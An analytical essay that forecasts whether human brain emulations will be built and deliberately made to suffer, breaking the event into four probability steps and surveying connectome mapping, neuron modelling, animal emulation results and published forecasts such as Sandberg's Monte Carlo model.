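# How likely is it that emulated minds will be created and deliberately made to suffer?

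## What event is being forecast?

Whole-brain emulation is a possible future technology for copying a particular brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic method, which is to scan the structure of one brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on hardware so that it behaves much as the original did. Nobody can do this with a human brain today. If somebody could, and if the copy had experiences, it might be able to suffer, and whoever controlled the computer would control how much and for how long. The forecast is the probability that someone will deliberately make an emulation suffer.

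Suppose a woman pays a cryonics company to store her brain at a very low temperature after her legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive her. Decades later the company fails and a private buyer acquires the brain. He scans it, runs the copy on his own computers and keeps it in distress for a century.

The century is measured in subjective time, as the copy experiences it. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that an emulation may run at a different speed from its original, and Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, imagines a virtual world that runs uploaded minds at 10,000 times the normal rate. At that rate, the buyer's century would take less than four days. "Emulation" also means a single running copy, so a buyer who starts the software twice has two emulations.

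### Emulation and simulation

Now suppose the buyer has only the woman's diary, not her brain, and he trains a language model on it (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text and produces more text like it). *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a diary-trained model like this to distinguish simulation from emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably. The model is a simulation because it matches outputs without necessarily reproducing the process that caused them. It might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that she never wrote down, it would probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the brain of the person who wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none, because it reproduces the brain's internal causal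 processes at some chosen level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O(t) its outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The rule f takes the brain from one state to the next, and g turns a state into behaviour. A computer model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The diary model can print "please stop" because the woman once wrote sentences like that, whereas an emulation would print it because it had passed through the states that made her say such things.

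Taken strictly, this definition would probably exclude every brain. Brains very likely contain chaotic dynamics, so tiny initial differences between the copy and the original would grow until the two behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy's behaviour would then be indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

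Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. They also describe a "minimal brain emulation", a minimum standard that covers things like cell types and the accuracy of the connectome (the map of all the neurons in a nervous system and their connections). They measure faithfulness separately, so a model can meet this standard and still predict the original brain badly.

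Sandberg and Bostrom also define a "mind emulation" as a brain emulation good enough to produce the effects of a mind, including experience, and a "person emulation" as one that reproduces a particular mind. For this forecast, the buyer's victim has to be a mind emulation but doesn't have to be the same person as the woman who was copied. If the copy is a confused stranger with half her memories, someone is still suffering on the buyer's machine.

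That also settles that "simulated suffering" means real suffering in a simulated mind, not a depiction of suffering. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* gives an example of a depiction, the footballer Jerry Rice in a 1990s video game. Nobody is hurt when he is tackled in the game. Human reactions are a poor guide to the difference. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* points out that people flinch when someone stabs a lifelike doll, but feel much less when the victim is out of sight or the harm is presented as a number. An emulation in a data centre, with no face or voice, would be out of sight too.

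### What counts as deliberate

In this forecast, suffering is deliberate if the person or system running the emulation intends it, either as an end or as a means to something else. Suffering that is only a by-product does not count, even if that person or system foresees it. This rule defines what is being forecast and does not imply that either kind of suffering is worse. The emulation might not be able to tell the two apart.

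Cruelty for its own sake clearly counts, because the buyer wants the copy to suffer.

Pain used as punishment or as a threat also counts. A jailer may take no pleasure in the pain, and an extortionist may care only about the ransom, but both plans require the emulation to suffer. A threat that nobody carries out does not count unless the threat itself keeps the emulation in distress.

A painful experiment is harder to classify. Gizmodo reports a proposal by Anders Sandberg, first author of the 2008 roadmap, that scientists should give virtual painkillers to virtual mice. The proposal can also be used to test whether an experimenter intends the pain. She could be offered a painkiller that would leave her results intact. If she accepts, she foresaw the pain but did not want it, and the case does not count. If she refuses because pain is what she is studying, the pain is her means and the case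 counts, however good her reasons.

Distress caused by a defect in an emulation does not count. Gizmodo notes that faulty emulations could experience their own defects, and MercatorNet reports Sandberg's worry that software could develop schizophrenia or anorexia. He suggests that if ethics forbade switching such emulations off, they might accumulate into a large population of "patients". That could be a great deal of suffering, but no one would have intended it. It would count only if an owner discovered the fault and kept the emulation running because it was in distress.

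These rules exclude some of the published cases most similar to the opening case. Story writes about what he calls Trap Situations, in which a life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person has no means of ending it. In his virtual world, a technology company forbids residents to terminate themselves because it profits from them. A revived cryonics customer lives through 500,000 years of unbearable tedium there while fifty years pass outside. The company wants the revenue, not the tedium, so the suffering is not deliberate. In another of his examples, researchers perform painful experiments on revived people, and whether this counts depends on the painkiller test. He also mentions agony inflicted as punishment by beings who run our own world as a simulation and disapprove of cryonics, but he sets this aside as an idle possibility that no evidence supports.

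The probability that emulations are deliberately made to suffer must be lower than the probability that they suffer at all, perhaps much lower. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts about digital minds, which are computer systems capable of subjective experience, whether or not they copy a brain. The participants who gave reasons to expect bad lives for such minds mostly described neglect, such as designers optimising for usefulness, painful training, dull work and missing legal protection. Abuse and use as entertainment also came up, but that worry was partly about users who fail to recognise that the system feels anything, and such users do not intend to cause real suffering.

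### How the wording changes the answer

Two forecasters can agree about the world and still give very different numbers, because they have different events in mind.

The narrow event occurs if even one buyer deliberately makes one copy suffer. *Risks of astronomical suffering* defines s-risks as risks of suffering vastly beyond everything that has existed on Earth so far. A forecaster who works on s-risks therefore has a far larger event in mind and should give it a lower probability. The number of emulations matters for the narrow event too, since each one is a possible victim. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 51 people estimated the largest number of humans who would be uploaded in any five-year period if an emulation succeeds by 2100. The middle half of their distribution, in Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), ran from about 850 people to about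 31 million.

The forecast can have a deadline, such as 2100, or cover all future time. With a deadline, the event counts only if the technology arrives and someone misuses it before then. Without one, the probability depends on the hazard rate (the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before) and on how that rate changes over the centuries. A forecaster can consistently think the event is unlikely by 2100 but likely eventually.

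The forecast could cover only emulations of human brains, or those of any animal. Emulating an animal brain is easier to achieve, since Zanichelli and colleagues find meaningful progress towards emulation only in small organisms such as worms, flies and larval fish. But many people would doubt that some of these small nervous systems can suffer at all, so including all animals may raise the estimated chance of emulation while lowering the chance that the emulated brain can suffer.

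An emulated mind could be made to suffer for a subjective hour or a subjective lifetime, and the two would differ greatly in cost. In Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019), the median estimate from 41 forecasters was about $7,200 for one subjective hour. A subjective century, or roughly 877,000 hours, would cost about $6.3 billion at that price and about $97 million at the forecasters' lower quartile of $110 an hour. At prices like these, many people could afford an hour but almost nobody could afford a century. These are guesses about the first emulation, though, and later ones would presumably be cheaper.

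Copying and restoring emulations makes their suffering harder to count. Sandberg notes in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an owner could start an emulation several times, stop it, delete it and restore it from a backup. An owner who puts an emulation through one terrible hour, restores the backup and repeats this a thousand times has caused a thousand hours of distress, but no emulation remembers more than one of them.

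The central wording is then: *by the end of 2100, at least one person or system runs an emulation of a human brain in order to make it suffer, and it does suffer, for at least a subjective lifetime.* Repeated hours do not count as a lifetime. The opening case qualifies if the copy can suffer and the buyer acts by the end of 2100.

### Four steps

Four things have to be true together for the event to happen.

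- **B**: someone builds a working emulation of a human brain by the date.
- **S**: an emulation of this kind can suffer.
- **W**: someone wants an emulation to suffer for a long time.
- **R**: someone with that wish gets a runnable copy and runs it that way by the date.

The probability of the event is

P = P(B) × P(S given B) × P(W given B and S) × P(R given B, S and W)

The conditional probability P(S given B) is the chance that emulations can suffer, counting only the futures in which someone builds one. Multiplying the four terms gives the chance that all four steps hold, however strongly they depend on each other.

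People who estimate their chances of revival after cryonic preservation have used the same method for years. *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* treats the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of the cryonics organisation as dependent steps, so its second guess covers only the futures in which society survives and the organisation fails anyway. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* covers the related mistake of counting one obstacle twice. If two questions describe the same obstacle, the first should take nearly all of the probability and the second almost none. That mistake is easy to make here too. Laws against mistreating emulations would mostly make it harder to get a copy and run it, which is R. A forecaster who also lowers W because of those laws counts them twice and ends up with too low an estimate.

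Multiplying the probabilities can make the event unlikely even when no single step is. Four steps at one half each (invented figures) give one in sixteen. The product also can't exceed its smallest term. Someone who gives S one chance in a thousand, because she thinks no computer could feel anything, can therefore put the whole forecast at no more than one in a thousand and stop there. A functionalist, who holds that a state counts as pain because of what it does in a system and not because of what the system is made of, has no such shortcut and must estimate W and R as well.

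Sandberg's rule for this uncertainty, quoted in BioEdge, is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. This is advice on how to act while S is unknown, not a reason to set S at 100%.

The deadline applies to both B and R. If the first human emulation runs in 2099, only a year remains for someone to misuse one. The short window matters less if emulations are fast, since at Story's speed an emulation would experience a century in about three days.

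### The missing forecast

Nobody appears to have published a probability for this event, and neither Metaculus nor the play-money market Manifold appears to have an open question on it. There are forecasts of its parts and of related events.

The expert survey by Caviola and Saad is the closest in subject. Its questionnaire, *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios* (2025), covers emulations, giving a human brain emulation as an example of a digital mind. But when Caviola and Saad asked whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative on balance, they told participants to assume that the first such mind would be a machine-learning system. The balance is also the wrong measure here, since a world with billions of contented digital minds could still contain the buyer and his victim. The survey's heading "Deliberate Creation" refers to whether people will make digital minds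 on purpose, not whether they will deliberately make them suffer.

Other forecasts stop at B. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates when the technology might arrive. A Manifold market, *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?*, requires B and also that more than 75% of philosophers of mind agree that the procedure preserves the person's identity. The second requirement is irrelevant here, because a copy can suffer without being the same person as the original. Traders might also bet against the market because they doubt that philosophers will ever agree, which has no bearing on whether B happens.

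The closest prediction market on how emulations would be treated is on whether, if human brain emulations are created, the 10 nations with the highest GDP will all have granted them human rights a year later. It is only loosely relevant to R, because legal rights do not stop a private owner from mistreating an emulation on his own hardware.

Story assigns no probability to his traps. He doesn't need one, because a live possibility is enough to challenge the claim that cryonics is a bet with no downside. The one informal figure comes from a supporter of cryonics. *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager* puts the chance of revival into a very nice world above one in three, and the chance of revival into an inescapable hell at no more than that. That ceiling is very high, and it covers every sort of hell, including those that nobody intends and those that don't run on a computer.

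## What must be built before a human brain can be emulated?

When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, whole-brain emulation was largely theoretical. Since then, researchers have mapped the neurons of a fly's brain and run rough models of it on a computer, but they have not emulated a mouse, let alone a person. In a September 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three capabilities: recording the activity of living brains, mapping the structure of dead ones, and running a model built from both kinds of data with a body to control. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem.

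### Recording a living brain

Neurons communicate mainly through spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. A modeller needs recordings of these spikes to help set the model's parameters, such as how readily each neuron fires, and to test the finished model.

Hospital scanners can't supply such recordings. Functional MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of millions. Fine electrodes inserted into the brain can record individual spikes, but only from hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Researchers can also genetically alter an animal so that its neurons light up when active, then film them through a microscope. This method, called calcium imaging, covers far more neurons, but often at only 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to separate the individual spikes of many cells.

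The best subject so far for recording brain activity is the larval zebrafish, because its brain is transparent. One team filmed more than 70,000 of a larva's roughly 100,000 neurons about once a second. Another used indicators that respond directly to voltage and reached more than 200 frames a second, but only for a quarter to a third of the neurons and in a single fish. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons, recordings cover about half. In mice, recordings cover up to a million neurons, a little over 1% of the brain, at two frames a second. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method yet records more than 90% of the neurons in any organism at the level of single spikes. *Research Report*, on the project's website, sets the threshold for a "whole brain" at 95% instead of 90%.

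Neural recording has improved quickly in small animals but remains limited in humans. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that the number of neurons recorded at once in small animals has grown about 100-fold in 25 years. In humans, researchers have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once during brain surgery, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. The implant company Neuralink reports that three people have used its 1,024-electrode device for more than 4,900 hours, but even if every electrode isolated one neuron, the device would sample only one in 84 million of the brain's neurons.

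Better microscopes probably won't close that gap. Brain tissue scatters light, so in mice they can show single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 mm. Calcium imaging also requires genetic changes that researchers can't ethically make in people. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a complete recording of a human brain at single-neuron resolution will never be possible.

The buyer with a frozen brain is in a worse position, because his brain has no activity left to record. Scientists would have to infer how its neurons behaved from their structure and from what is known about other brains.

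### Mapping a dead one

To map a connectome, technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows every neuron from one slice to the next. People then proofread the result, correcting the software's mistakes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so each voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel) has to be about 10 to 20 nanometres across. If each slice is 20 nanometres thick, one millimetre of fibre runs through 50,000 images, and an error in any of them can attach the fibre to the wrong neuron.

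The table shows the scale of the task for the five organisms that Zanichelli and colleagues cover. The data volumes assume 10-nanometre voxels at two bytes each. The zebrafish's data volume is calculated from its brain volume in the same way.

| Organism | Neurons | Raw image data (terabytes) | Wiring map by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | 4–12 | about ten datasets |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 160 | whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished |
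| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 80 | complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 2–2.8 billion | 1 mm³, about 0.00007% of the brain |

The human sample came from an epilepsy operation. Software found about 16,000 cells in it and 150 million synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), but the first release included only 104 proofread cells.

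Compression makes storage a smaller obstacle than it looks. Uncompressed images of a human brain would take up two billion terabytes, an eighth of one estimate of the world's digital storage in 2025. Existing methods can shrink such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the later tracing, which would reduce the total to roughly 20 million terabytes, the capacity of several large data centres.

Imaging time is harder to shrink. A mouse brain contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, and the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, manage about 2 × 10⁸ voxels a second once stoppages are included. So one mouse takes

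5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 microscope-years.

Twenty microscopes could image a mouse brain in four years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would need about 190,000 microscope-years, or 19,000 microscopes running continuously for a decade. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a higher published estimate of about 30,000 microscopes. An advanced microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million to set up, and only a handful of facilities own several.

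People then have to proofread the result. Proofreading the fly brain took 33 person-years. At the same effort per neuron, a human brain would take about 20 million person-years, and mammalian neurons are harder to proofread. Proofreaders spent about 19 minutes on each fly neuron but more than 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human sample. Proofreading the local branches of one mouse pyramidal cell, a large neuron that is among the hardest to trace, takes an estimated 40 hours, which would cost about $400 at $10 an hour.

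The total cost per neuron has nonetheless fallen from about $16,500 for the original *C. elegans* connectome of 1986 to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human brain. The human threshold works out to about $1.16 a neuron, and the same summary projects a cost of about $1 a neuron by 2030.

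That projection seems optimistic. The cost fell 165-fold in about four decades, and it would have to fall another hundredfold in five years while the neurons got harder to trace. The best argument for it is automation. A 2025 preprint on an AI proofreading system called PATHFINDER reports an 84-fold gain in throughput on high-quality images. If the cost fell by the same factor, the $400 mouse cell would cost about $5. The average human neuron might well be cheaper, since 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum and are not pyramidal cells. But Zanichelli and colleagues caution that PATHFINDER's result still needs validation on other datasets and kinds of microscope.

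### Running the copy

With a map in hand, the modeller replaces each neuron with equations. One of the simplest versions is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the cell as a leaky container of charge:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u_rest is its resting value, I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how fast the charge leaks away. When u passes a threshold, the model neuron spikes and u drops back. Simulating a millisecond of this takes as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, and it can take more than a thousand operations per simulated millisecond. Other models divide the neuron into compartments so that its branches can behave differently. Simulating every atom is impractical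 at this scale, since such simulations usually cover far less than a millisecond.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a mouse brain takes 300,000 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons need the same, emulating all 86 billion would take 26 to 344 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second) and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. The Blackwell Ultra, a leading AI chip in 2025, holds 288 gigabytes, so the memory alone would require roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips. At this scale, memory and the connections between chips are the main hardware bottlenecks, rather than processing speed.

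Researchers have already simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. The Digital Twin Brain, a model by Lu and colleagues, has 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Its activity correlated at 0.75 with real fMRI signals across the cortex. It is a simulation rather than an emulation because Lu and colleagues had no map of individual connections and generated them statistically from MRI and other scans. It also has only 47.8 trillion synapses, while the human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion. The model is therefore evidence that computers can handle the number of neurons in a human brain, but it provides very little evidence that they can meet the other requirements for emulation.

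It also took 65 to 119 seconds to simulate one second. Even at the faster speed, an emulation would need 5,200 years to live through a subjective lifetime of 80 years. The forecast ends in 2100, so an emulation has to run at close to real time or faster to satisfy its central wording.

The model also needs a body, which can be simulated. Movement changes what the brain senses, and what it senses affects its next movement. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that people who lose sensory input or movement develop deficits, so an emulation with no input might not stay stable for long. Physics software written for robotics can already simulate simple bodies and surroundings.

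### Which details matter

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the problem into scanning, which copies the wiring of one brain, and functionalization, which means working out the rules by which neurons turn inputs into outputs. Even a perfect scan can't be used to emulate a brain without those rules.

The worm is the clearest evidence for this. It has only 300 neurons and its connectome has been available since 1986, but nobody has completely emulated it. A connectome records which neurons touch and how many synapses they share. It doesn't show how strong each synapse is, how fast it acts or how much input makes the receiving neuron fire. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light, recorded the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict,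 because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

Recording more activity would help, but many different combinations of parameters can produce the same activity, so a model can match the recordings and still have the wrong mechanism. Experimenters get around this in worms and flies by switching neurons on and off, but they can't switch individual neurons in living people.

Zanichelli and colleagues treat the level of detail that an emulation needs as an open, empirical question. The main candidates are:

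- **Neuromodulators.** These are chemicals, such as dopamine and many small proteins, that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The worm alone has more than 300 neuropeptides, and no simulation of it includes them. Researchers have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, but have sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides.
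- **Gap junctions.** These link neurons electrically, across a space of about two nanometres. Electron microscopy often misses them.
- **Proteins at the synapse.** The types of receptor and ion channel present help to determine how strongly a neuron responds. Electron microscopy captures very little of this.
- **Glia.** These are the brain's non-neuronal cells. They influence neural activity to some extent, but their importance for an emulation is unclear.

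If all of these matter, and their effects differ from one neuron to the next, a human emulation may be very far away. But there is some evidence that the task could be easier. Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. If other properties are also visible in the structure, a good enough scan could replace the recordings that nobody can make.

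Newer scanning methods should help here. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells until synapses are large enough to see with a light microscope. They can then label particular molecules as well as trace the wiring. Researchers have used one such method, LICONN, to trace neurons densely in mouse cortex and mark gap junctions. It is about twelve times slower than the fastest electron microscopes, but uses much cheaper equipment.

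Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning the rules in worms, flies and fish, where scientists can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to scans of larger brains. The transfer is the plan's weak point, because many of the worm's neurons use graded signals instead of spikes, and a fly's brain is organised very differently from a mammal's. The mouse would be the first real test, but it is also the first animal whose brain is too large for anyone to check the answer throughout.

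### What animal models have reproduced

The most impressive result is a model of the fly brain. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built it from more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses in the fly connectome, treating every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The only free parameter was how strongly one synapse affects the next cell. They set it using one known reflex, in which a fly extends its feeding tube when sugar touches its taste neurons. The model correctly made 91% of 164 experimental predictions about feeding and grooming, including which neurons would stop a behaviour when silenced.

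This is a surprisingly good score for a model that leaves out gap junctions and almost all neuromodulation, and it suggests that wiring explains much of how simple reflexes work. But the two circuits were already well understood, and Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that calls the results encouraging. The model's neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. As of that report, nobody had built a fly model in which the whole brain was active at its normal resting level.

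The best worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), moves a simulated body with 96 muscles towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. It includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces only that behaviour. Its developers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled real recordings, so some of the resemblance comes from that tuning.

Liu and colleagues built a simulated zebrafish, and then a robot, that held its place in flowing water using only vision. Their program represents whole groups of neurons as single units, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation by the definition used here.

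Computer models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. Billeh and colleagues (2020) at the Allen Institute modelled a patch of visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, or about 0.3% of the neurons in a mouse's brain. The model matched recorded firing rates and the neurons' preferences for particular directions of movement, and other experiments later confirmed some of its predictions. It got another electrical measure wrong in a later comparison, and researchers had to adjust its connections.

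### What would count as success

One way to test an emulation is to check how well it predicts neural activity. In ZAPBench, a benchmark built on the zebrafish recordings, a model receives 10 seconds of activity and predicts the next 30. Its score is the average error across more than 70,000 neurons. But a neural network trained only on the recordings could do well on this test and still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

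Another option is to judge behaviour. Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if it copes with new surroundings, threats and tasks as a real one would. But a model could pass this test, too, for the wrong internal reasons. Intervening on neurons is a more telling test. If silencing a neuron repeatedly has the same effect in the model as in the animal, including for neurons the modeller didn't use for tuning, then the model probably has the right internal causes. Shiu and colleagues did this on a small scale. The field does not yet have benchmarks that combine all three kinds of test, though Zanichelli and colleagues have called for them.

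No existing model would pass. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, states that no brain has a validated working model, not even one with a few hundred neurons. It also argues that the main difficulty has moved from collecting data to building and validating models. It has a reason to stress modelling, because it makes this argument while introducing its own modelling challenge. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* disagrees, saying that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The evidence from the worm supports both sides to some extent. Researchers have had its wiring data for decades without producing an emulation, but what they lacked was mostly data on what the neurons do.

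Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay based on the same research, predicts that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but that emulating mice and humans would take enormous investment. The prediction about flies and fish larvae is plausible if "emulation" means a whole-brain model with an accurate connectome, but much less certain if the model must also pass the intervention test.

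### What a mind in distress would need

Someone who wants a copy to suffer could use a less faithful one, because the victim doesn't have to be the same person as the original. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their report, so their findings bear on this only indirectly. Those findings do suggest that some requirements would be easier to meet.

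He could use anyone's brain, so he could choose the best preserved. He could fill gaps in the scan with typical values from other brains. The first worm connectome was itself a composite of several animals. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both behave like worms. If human brains are similarly tolerant, a large part of the wiring may matter much less for having a mind than for being a particular person. Tolerating errors would also save money, because proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of current electron-microscope projects. A generic simulated body might be enough too, since the main arguments for copying the original body concern the person's identity and learned skills.

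He must still image and run the brain's 86 billion neurons. He could avoid the scan by generating the wiring statistically, as Lu and colleagues did, but the result would not copy any particular brain, so it would fall outside this forecast. The model must also stay active and stable for a subjective lifetime. This use can tolerate only errors that produce a different person. Errors in the general rules for how neurons behave could instead leave the model silent or in something like a permanent seizure, and then there may be no mind to suffer.

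An emulation made to suffer might need more accurate chemistry than one made to preserve a person's identity. People who think that the brain alone carries identity often treat hormones and moods as passing states, which an emulation could get roughly right without losing the person. But if distress depends heavily on neuromodulators, a copy made to suffer would need the chemistry that current models mostly omit, even if it could do without the person's memories.

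So the technical bar is lower than for a faithful, identity-preserving copy, but probably not by much. The main difference is that the scan can be less accurate. Any working human mind still requires functionalization, which is the largest unsolved problem. A forecaster who starts from an estimate for a faithful copy should raise P(B) somewhat for this event, but by less if she expects the first human emulations to come from scientific or medical projects, which would aim for an accurate copy anyway.

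## When, if ever, do forecasters expect a human emulation?

Published estimates for the first human emulation run from the 2060s to the 2120s. The forecasters were answering different questions, and some of the dates apply only if emulation is possible. For this forecast, each date has to be converted into an estimate of P(B), the chance that someone builds a working emulation of a human brain by the end of 2100.

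### Sandberg's 2014 model

The most explicit estimate comes from Sandberg, who built a Monte Carlo model. In a model of this kind, a computer draws the unknown quantities at random, works out the result, and repeats the process many times to see how the results spread. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures. Each run has five draws:

1. **Resolution.** The program picks how much detail an emulation needs. The draws centre on detailed electrophysiology, meaning the electrical behaviour of individual neurons, because experts at a workshop had favoured roughly that level. The level of detail determines C, the computing power that the emulation requires.
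2. **Budget.** A project can spend D dollars on computing, somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold band equally likely.
3. **Computing trend.** The program fits an S-shaped curve to a random resampling of historical data on computer prices. The curve gives M(t), the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, and it eventually levels off.
4. **Scanning date.** Serious work on scanning starts at some point in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of another ten.
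5. **Neuroscience date.** Learning to turn a scan into a running model begins at the same time as scanning, but its duration is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × D reaches C. The emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements does:

T(arrival) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

If a run gave 2049 for hardware, 2038 for scanning and 2061 for neuroscience (invented dates), the emulation would arrive in 2061.

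Only 2.4% of the successful runs produced an emulation before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These dates count only the runs that produced an emulation. In 20% of all runs, computing power levelled off before it was sufficient, and no emulation ever arrived. If those runs are included, only 40% had produced an emulation by 2064, and the halfway point moves to about 2072. The 2064 date does not come from the 2008 roadmap, in which Sandberg and Bostrom gave dates for when computers would be powerful enough, such as 2019 for a model at the level of spiking neurons.

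Sandberg also assumes that emulation is possible in principle. He notes that it won't happen if brains are not computable or if scans cannot capture the relevant data, but he leaves this possibility out of the model because he thinks nobody can estimate its probability. The 80% success rate is therefore conditional on emulation being possible.

The results depend heavily on the projected trend in computing. Sandberg puts the chance of success after this century at about 10%, which implies a chance of 70% or slightly more by 2100. When he used an older set of computer prices, the median for successful runs was earlier, at 2059, but 51% of runs failed, which puts the chance by 2100 between 37% and 49%. He also tried a plain exponential curve, which has no ceiling, so hardware always becomes good enough eventually. But that curve follows the slower long-run trend instead of the speed-up after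 2000, and the median moved to 2115, with a chance of just under 25% by 2100.

Sandberg's model gives anything from under 25% to over 70%, depending on how he extrapolates the price of computing. He says to treat the predictions with great skepticism, because they mostly combine his own guesses. The model is more useful for showing which guesses matter than for forecasting.

### What has changed since 2014

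Hardware was the last requirement to be met in most of Sandberg's runs, but it looks like less of an obstacle now. Large clusters of existing chips could supply the processing power a human emulation needs, by Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 estimate.

This holds only if modelling neurons is enough. Sandberg found that emulation becomes unlikely if it requires more than 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which is about 10¹⁵ times the 2025 estimate and roughly what a model of all the brain's proteins would need. If each protein does have to be modelled, hardware is again the main problem.

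Scanning, however, now looks harder than Sandberg allowed for in his model. His budget covers only computing, and he lists the cost of scanning among the things a better model should include. At recent prices, the wiring map alone would cost thousands of times his largest budget.

The price is falling, though. Asimov Press' essay cites an estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Its author says he used to find brain emulation absurd, but after a year of research he sees a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, partly by swelling the tissue to twenty times its normal size. That would be about $1.40 a neuron. At the same price, a human brain would cost around $120 billion, so a government or a very rich company would have to fund it.

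Sandberg's forecast also depends on when industrial scanning starts. He assumed that by 2044 scanning would change from small exploratory projects into an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. No such effort exists for the human brain, so the runs in which it began in the 2010s can be discarded. Neuroscience has also progressed slowly, even in the worm.

If Sandberg reran the model today, the hardware dates would probably move earlier and the scanning and neuroscience dates later. It isn't obvious which change would have the larger effect. Fewer runs would probably fail to produce an emulation, since most failures came from hardware that never became good enough, but an emulation as early as the 2040s or 2050s looks less likely.

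Which technology arrives last also affects how much warning there would be. If it is hardware, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone will be able to see that a human emulation is coming. If it is neuroscience, Sandberg thinks the breakthrough could be sudden, after a long period in which outsiders saw no progress and stopped paying attention.

### What neuroscientists expect

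*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, *PLOS One*, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists from two groups between August and October 2024. The first group was researchers who study engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. Of the 273 who could be reached by email, 33 responded (12.1%). The second was people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 responded (7.3%). The engram researchers received a $75 gift card for finishing, and the COSYNE group received a $20 one.

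Low response rates are a problem if people who like the idea of emulation are more likely to answer. The invitation reduced that risk by describing the survey only as about the neuroscience of memory. But respondents found out what it was about as they went along, and only 230 of the 312 finished. Those who left early had similar ages, degrees and publication records to those who stayed, but it is unknown whether they had similar opinions about emulation.

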